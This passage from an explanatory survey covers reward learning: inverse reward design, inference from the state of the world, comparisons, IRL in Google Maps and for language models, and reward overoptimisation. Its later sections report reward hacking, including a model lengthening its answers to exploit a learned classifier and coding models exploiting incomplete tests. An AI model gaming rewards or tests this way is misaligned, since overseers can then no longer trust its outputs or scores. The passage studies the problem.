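One reply is to consider many more rewards. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on these games mostly used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. Another reply comes from the lava experiments, which show that a robot can be wary of something its designer never named, as long as its raw measurements register the difference. Neither deals with Carey's sign error, which makes every candidate wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design won't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation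 to the true reward.

### Other choices that carry information

People reveal what they want in many other ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices from a set of options. Each option corresponds to some robot behaviour, and the model assumes that people choose between these behaviours Boltzmann-rationally.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
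|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route she could have driven | The route itself |
| Comparison | Two recorded trips | The trip itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The planned route, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Standing still, or finishing the planned route |
| Written reward | Every function the designer could have written | What the robot does with it in training |
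| State of the park | Every state the park could be in | The past behaviour that would have led there |

The same model applies to language. Never moving would satisfy an instruction to keep off the flowers, but someone who wanted the listener to stay still would have asked for that.

We often have to guess which options a person was choosing between, and a wrong guess can distort what we infer. Suppose the robot is about to cross the bed and the gardener switches it off. If her only alternative was to let it cross, standing still (worth 0) must be better than crossing (worth $9 - c$), so $c$ is more than 9. But perhaps she means to turn the robot round and send it along the path. Then, ignoring the delay, we can infer only that $c$ is more than 0.9. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk, and also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses, since someone who hits the off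 switch has chosen not to give the robot a gentle push instead.

### What untouched flowers reveal

Inverse reward design leaves the robot in the park unsure about flowers, but it can look at the bed. If people have been driving past for months and the tulips are still standing, somebody has probably been avoiding them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an inference. Their algorithm considers every past trajectory $\tau$ that could have ended in the present state $s_0$ and adds up the probabilities:

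$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make the present state most probable, using the maximum causal entropy model of the person.

Suppose the robot knows that a Boltzmann-rational gardener has made ten trips. The probability that the flowers are still untouched is about 85% if $c = 5$, compared with about 4 in a million if $c = 0$. After a single trip, the probabilities would be 98% and 29%, so the robot needs some idea of how long people have been there.

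Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, adding the inferred reward to an incomplete written one. A robot sent to a door walked round a vase that the written reward didn't mention. Another saw two apples in a basket and went on picking apples, though its written reward was zero. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot that only minimised changes broke the train to keep it in place, while the robot using inference left it alone. When the train needed a new battery, the robot using inference supplied one, because a battery was missing and the train was still running. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports that a later version, Deep RLSP, behaves the same way in these worlds.

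The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that the previous occupant, Alice, would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase. Overestimating how long she had been there made it seem that she didn't want apples much, because she would have picked only two in 100 steps.

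The present state also isn't always what people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a messy room will not lead the robot to value tidiness, even if its owner has just asked for the room to be cleaned. Good states also don't always result from human effort. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there.

### Reward models and IRL

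Comparisons have become an important source of learned rewards, notably for language models. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. If $G(\zeta)$ is the total reward of a piece of behaviour $\zeta$, the usual assumption is that

$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1))}{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_2))}.$$

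As in maximum-entropy IRL, the learner looks for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable. A policy then trains on that reward function and may exploit its errors.

Demonstrations and comparisons differ in the options the person chooses from. A demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, so IRL has to plan to compute the denominator of the choice probability. With a comparison, the denominator has two terms, and the learner only has to add up the rewards of two pieces of behaviour. The learner also doesn't have to guess what the options were or model how the person plans. The short-sighted gardener who crosses the bed because she can't see as far as the depot may still choose correctly between two complete recordings. She can also judge behaviour she couldn't perform herself.

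People can also compare things that no perfect expert would do, such as crossing the lawn and crossing the bed. If crossing the lawn is worth 6 and crossing the bed is worth 4, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the lawn 88% of the time, and we can infer the difference of 2 from the odds.

How much more comparisons reveal depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories still leave potential shaping undetermined if the potential is the same in all starting states. For example, the misleading reward from the park gives 4 for driving onto the flowers and nothing for leaving them for the depot. A trip across the bed is worth 4 under both this reward and the true one, so comparing whole trips cannot separate the two rewards, but comparing only the first steps can. Under the true reward, the first step onto the path is worth 5 more than the first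 step onto the bed, and people prefer it 99% of the time, whereas they would prefer it only 2% of the time under the misleading reward.

This works only if people judge the step by itself. Someone who also thinks about where each step leads will compare 8.1 with 4 under either reward, so her answers are no more informative than a demonstration. A similar ambiguity arises with language models. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, adding 100 to the score of every answer to that prompt changes none of the predicted choices.

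Comparisons made by someone who never errs reveal only her ranking of the outcomes. She ranks the path above the lawn and the lawn above the bed, whether $c$ is 5 or 6. That ranking doesn't determine whether a coin toss between the path and the bed is better than the lawn. With $c = 5$ the coin toss is worth 6.05 and the lawn 6, but with $c = 6$ the coin toss is worth only 5.55. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons can therefore be insufficient for choosing the best policy when outcomes are random.

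Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. Jeon and colleagues simulated both on grids of 25 by 25 squares, letting the learner choose its questions and averaging over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually ruled out more. A learner that could ask for either did best by starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons.

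## Do learned rewards work better than hand-written ones in practice?

A designer can write the reward by hand, learn it with IRL, or skip the reward and copy the expert's actions. A fair test would compare all three on the same task with the same data, but few studies do.

The best-known early success didn't compare learned and hand-written rewards. In 2006, Pieter Abbeel and three colleagues at Stanford flew a radio-controlled helicopter through flips, rolls and sideways circles without a pilot, which nobody had done before. They used a human pilot's flights to help find a reward and a model of the helicopter's dynamics, and an algorithm then computed a controller from both. Because the flights also contributed to the dynamics model, we can't credit the success to the reward alone.

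*Driving with Style* (Rosbach et al., 2019) compared two reward functions for automated driving in the same planner, one that an expert had tuned by hand and one that maximum-entropy IRL had learned from human drivers. The planner's trajectories were more like human ones with the learned reward. This measure favours the learned reward, though, because IRL trained it to imitate human trajectories. Driving more like a person also isn't necessarily safer.

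### Choosing routes in Google Maps

As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world use of IRL than Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned route preferences from 110 million trips (the Pittsburgh taxi study had about 13,000) on a road network with 200 million states. They compared the learned reward with a serious hand-written one, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

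A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For car trips worldwide, the fastest route was correct 38.9% of the time, the hand-written reward's route 42.8% and the learned reward's route 49.6%. The learned reward's relative gain over the hand-written one was about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which were tested in a smaller region, the gain was about 24%.

Results for cars in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

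| Reward | Learned parameters (worldwide) | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Learned neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Learned number for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus a number for each segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

A simple learned reward improved on the hand-written one by about three percentage points. Learning a separate number for every road segment gained more, and nobody could set 360 million numbers by hand. Some of these numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The learned reward corrected this with a large bonus on that segment.

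Learning a reward doesn't guarantee an improvement. One margin-based method, with a simple linear reward, matched only 42.4% of the routes, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned penalties. The learned rewards also depended on the hand-written one, because the researchers started training from it. They lacked some of the features behind the penalties, so the two kinds of reward may have used different information.

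The choice among probabilistic IRL algorithms made little difference. With the most flexible reward, their accuracies ranged from 49.9% to 50.3%. The most accurate one assumes that a driver weighs up many possible routes for the next ten steps and takes the best route after that. It also trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

Barnes and colleagues did not test behaviour cloning. They preferred learning a reward because a road segment's reward is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute the rewards in advance and find routes with an ordinary route-finding algorithm. But a model trained in one region predicted routes in other regions less accurately.

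The study measured agreement with the routes people drove, which may not be the routes they would have liked best. The drivers had navigation switched on, so some of them were probably following Google's existing suggestions. If so, the test somewhat favoured the older system, and the real gain may be larger.

### Robot benchmarks and progress scores

Most IRL methods alternate between updating the reward and improving a policy, which is slow. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this loop by first training a diffusion policy to copy the expert. The diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in small steps until it resembles an expert's. To do this, it must learn which small changes make an action more likely under the expert's policy $\pi$. The gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid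 s)$ with respect to the action gives these changes.

For a maximum-entropy expert with entropy weight $\alpha$, that gradient also describes the Q-values. The expert's policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = (Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha$, and $V(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, so

$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The method fits a Q-function with these slopes, estimates the matching state values, and subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value to get the reward. It trained two to three times as fast as the fastest earlier methods on four benchmarks, including a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand that turns a pen. It recovered rewards at least as well as the best earlier methods.

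The slopes don't determine the value of each state, so the method also estimates an offset for each one. Cao and colleagues showed that these offsets can't be determined from a single environment, so the method needs an additional assumption to set them.

Other researchers train a model to judge task progress from camera images instead of inferring what the expert wanted. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and any mistakes, such as dropping a bottle. Each stage is worth a fixed share of the target score, which rises steadily through a stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again. The trained model tracked this score more accurately than SARM, an earlier progress model.

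This approach is partly hand-written. People choose the rule for scoring progress, and the network learns to apply it to images. Designers can then reward a robot for increases in the score and penalise decreases. If we ignore discounting, the penalty for dropping a bottle cancels the reward for picking it up again, as in potential shaping, so a robot gains nothing by doing both. It can still gain reward by creating a scene that the model wrongly scores as a finished task. Every recording in the dataset ends in success, so the recordings include recoveries from mistakes but no task that stayed unfinished.

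### From copying text to learning a reward

Developers often train language models on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with several IRL methods. One of these minimises the following quantity, averaged over the expert's tokens:

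$$\lambda \big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The last term is the ordinary copying loss. The bracketed expression is the reward that a policy and a set of state values imply under Cao and colleagues' formula for maximum causal entropy experts. The method therefore copies the expert while keeping the implied reward small, and it reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when $\lambda = 0$.

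Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on summarising, translation and school mathematics. IRL slightly improved performance and made answers more varied. The method above needs no new text from the model during training, and each update on the smallest model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for copying the expert. GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a model that had already copied the expert, and it was very difficult to stabilise on one family of models.

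Letting the model practise on its own text improved accuracy very little. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can't take back a token it has written. A driving model, by contrast, can learn to steer a drifting car back to the middle of its lane.

### Copying, a learned reward and an exact check

Two later studies compared copying and IRL with training on an exact check of the final answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model to play two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy writes an answer, and the critic compares it with an expert's answer and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

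Allowing ties matters because once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic forced to choose between them can only guess, which adds noise to the policy's reward. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties, and 36.9% when the critic had to judge each answer alone.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to step-by-step solutions. They tested three models on three sets of questions. These are some of the results from both studies, in percent correct:

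| Study | Task and model | Copying | Learned reward | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Making 24 from four numbers, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | School mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
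| Fanconi and colleagues | Medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Mixed academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |

In the second study, the learned reward beat copying in seven of nine settings, and the exact check beat both in all nine. Several of the differences are within the margin of error of about two points either way. The table shows results for a reward that scores only the end of each solution. When the reward scored every token, training was less stable, and Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics dropped to 38.4%, far below its accuracy with copying.

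In the first study, the policy trained on the learned reward did better than copying partly because it could reason before answering. The expert's answers showed no working, so the copying model learned to answer straight away, while the policy trained on the learned reward could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Cai and colleagues also tried copying answers with explanations added by the untrained model. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on mathematics to 48.6%, still well below 57.5%, but on the number game this method did much worse than plain copying.

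Poetry has no exact check, so a model can either copy the expert's poems or train on a learned reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7B model's poems beat the expert's 25% of the time after training on the learned reward and 5.9% of the time after copying.

All the models in these two studies have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

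### Did the methods recover the reward?

A method can produce good answers without learning what makes an answer good. The critic in Cai and colleagues' study always compares two answers to the same question, one of which is the expert's during training. It doesn't give a score that people could inspect or compare across questions.

Fanconi and colleagues found that a critic mostly learns to recognise style if it is trained only to tell expert solutions from the model's own. They therefore labelled the model's solutions as good if they reached the expert's final answer and bad otherwise. On school mathematics, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. The correlation between the learned reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and then to 0.54 when the critic also trained on expert solutions with deliberate errors.

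Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing final answers. If the expert's answers are correct, comparing against them is practically the same as an exact check. The method still learns more than this from the demonstrations, because its reward can help locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the reward's sharpest drop fell near the error up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. But the inserted errors were wrong operators and altered numbers, the same kinds of error the critic had trained on.

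Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare with, so they checked how well their learned rewards correlated with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. The measures for summaries and translations count overlapping words or characters, so a reward can correlate with them quite well even if it doesn't reflect whether a text is true.

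Some researchers apply IRL to a finished language model to find out what its training rewarded. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes work by Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), who used a max-margin method on models trained on human feedback. They trained a network to turn a model's internal activations into a reward, and then trained other models on that reward.

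In principle, a model's outputs can reveal a good deal about its reward. If training maximises a reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_0$, then the best policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

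The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so someone with access to both models could work out how much more reward one answer earned than another, up to the scale $\beta$, but could not compare rewards across prompts. This assumes that training found the best policy. If training stopped early, the formula describes what the model learned, which may differ from what its developers rewarded.

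### Learned and hand-written rewards on the same measurements

Wiliński and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a learned and a hand-written reward for language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. A separate model scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hand-written reward was the average of these two scores. The learned reward came from a simple classifier for distinguishing GPT-5.1's answers from the trained model's, using the two scores, the answer's length and its mix of topics.

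The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties:

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Copying, then hand-written reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The learned reward was clearly better for Qwen and the hand-written one was clearly better for Gemma, so the study doesn't show that either is better in general. For both models, copying followed by training with the learned reward worked better than either step alone.

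How well copying works also depends on the amount of data. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, Qwen did better with only the learned reward (64.6%) than with only copying (57.9%). On a second dataset, however, the learned reward did better than copying even with 4,000 demonstrations.

### What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard?

A learned reward is also a stand-in for what people want, and an agent can exploit it like a hand-written one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this using a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised language models against them. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

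They described the second score as a function of $d$, the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the policy simply generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score, the curve is approximately

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gives a different curve that also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data delay the decline or make it less severe.

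Wiliński and colleagues found a newer example, which is clearer because their reward was simple enough to inspect. In one experiment, they trained the classifier once and then kept it fixed. It gave higher scores to longer answers, and as Qwen trained on this reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always rated Qwen's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. Qwen's win rate was 58.1%, below the 79.0% it had reached by copying alone.

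The classifier was trained on answers of ordinary length, and it extended the pattern to lengths outside that range. Because optimisation favours whatever earns the highest reward, it tends to push a policy into situations that the data did not cover and where the learned reward is too high.

Suppose people have rated individual steps in the park, and only 1% of the rated steps go onto the flower bed. The learner gives the flower-bed steps a reward of 0 instead of −5 and gets every other reward right, so its average error on the rated steps is only $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. But a robot that optimises this reward crosses the flowers on every trip, with a regret of 4.1. Half of its steps go onto the bed, so the average error on the steps it takes is 2.5.

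We can work out how small the average error must be to prevent this. If the average error is $\epsilon$ and every possible step makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, then no single step can have an error above $\epsilon/p$. Putting this into the earlier bound on regret gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\epsilon}{p(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the average error would have to be below 0.0005 to guarantee a regret below 1. For a language model, any particular answer makes up a tiny fraction of the data, so the bound is useless in practice.

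*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic datasets for which the regret can still be high. It also shows that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

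One remedy is to keep updating the reward as the policy changes. When Wiliński and colleagues retrained their classifier on Qwen's latest answers, the average answer length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%. But a person who noticed the problem could have fixed it almost as well by removing length from the classifier's inputs, which gave a win rate of 83.7% even without retraining.

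Retraining also makes the reward less useful for training new models, a weakness GAIL shares. By the end, the updated classifier could barely distinguish Qwen's answers from the expert's, so it could provide little training signal to a new model.

### When is it better to write the reward?

A hand-written reward is the better choice when a simple check captures what people want. In the studies by Cai and Fanconi and their colleagues, an exact check of the answer always beat a reward learned from demonstrations. An exact check also doesn't require training a critic, and optimising it can't make a wrong answer count as right. But it is hard to find a check that covers the whole objective. For example, coding models have exploited software tests that didn't.

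Designers can also hand-write the part of the reward that they can check and learn the rest. Wiliński and colleagues cite a 2026 method called VARL, which combines exact checks with a classifier trained on human demonstrations. The checks reward correct answers, and the classifier discourages the model from reaching them in ways that no human would.

The park robot's reward can be divided in the same way. The designer can write the reward of 10 by hand, because it is easy to check whether a parcel has reached the depot. The robot can learn $c$ from the gardener, since nobody knows exactly how much the flowers are worth.
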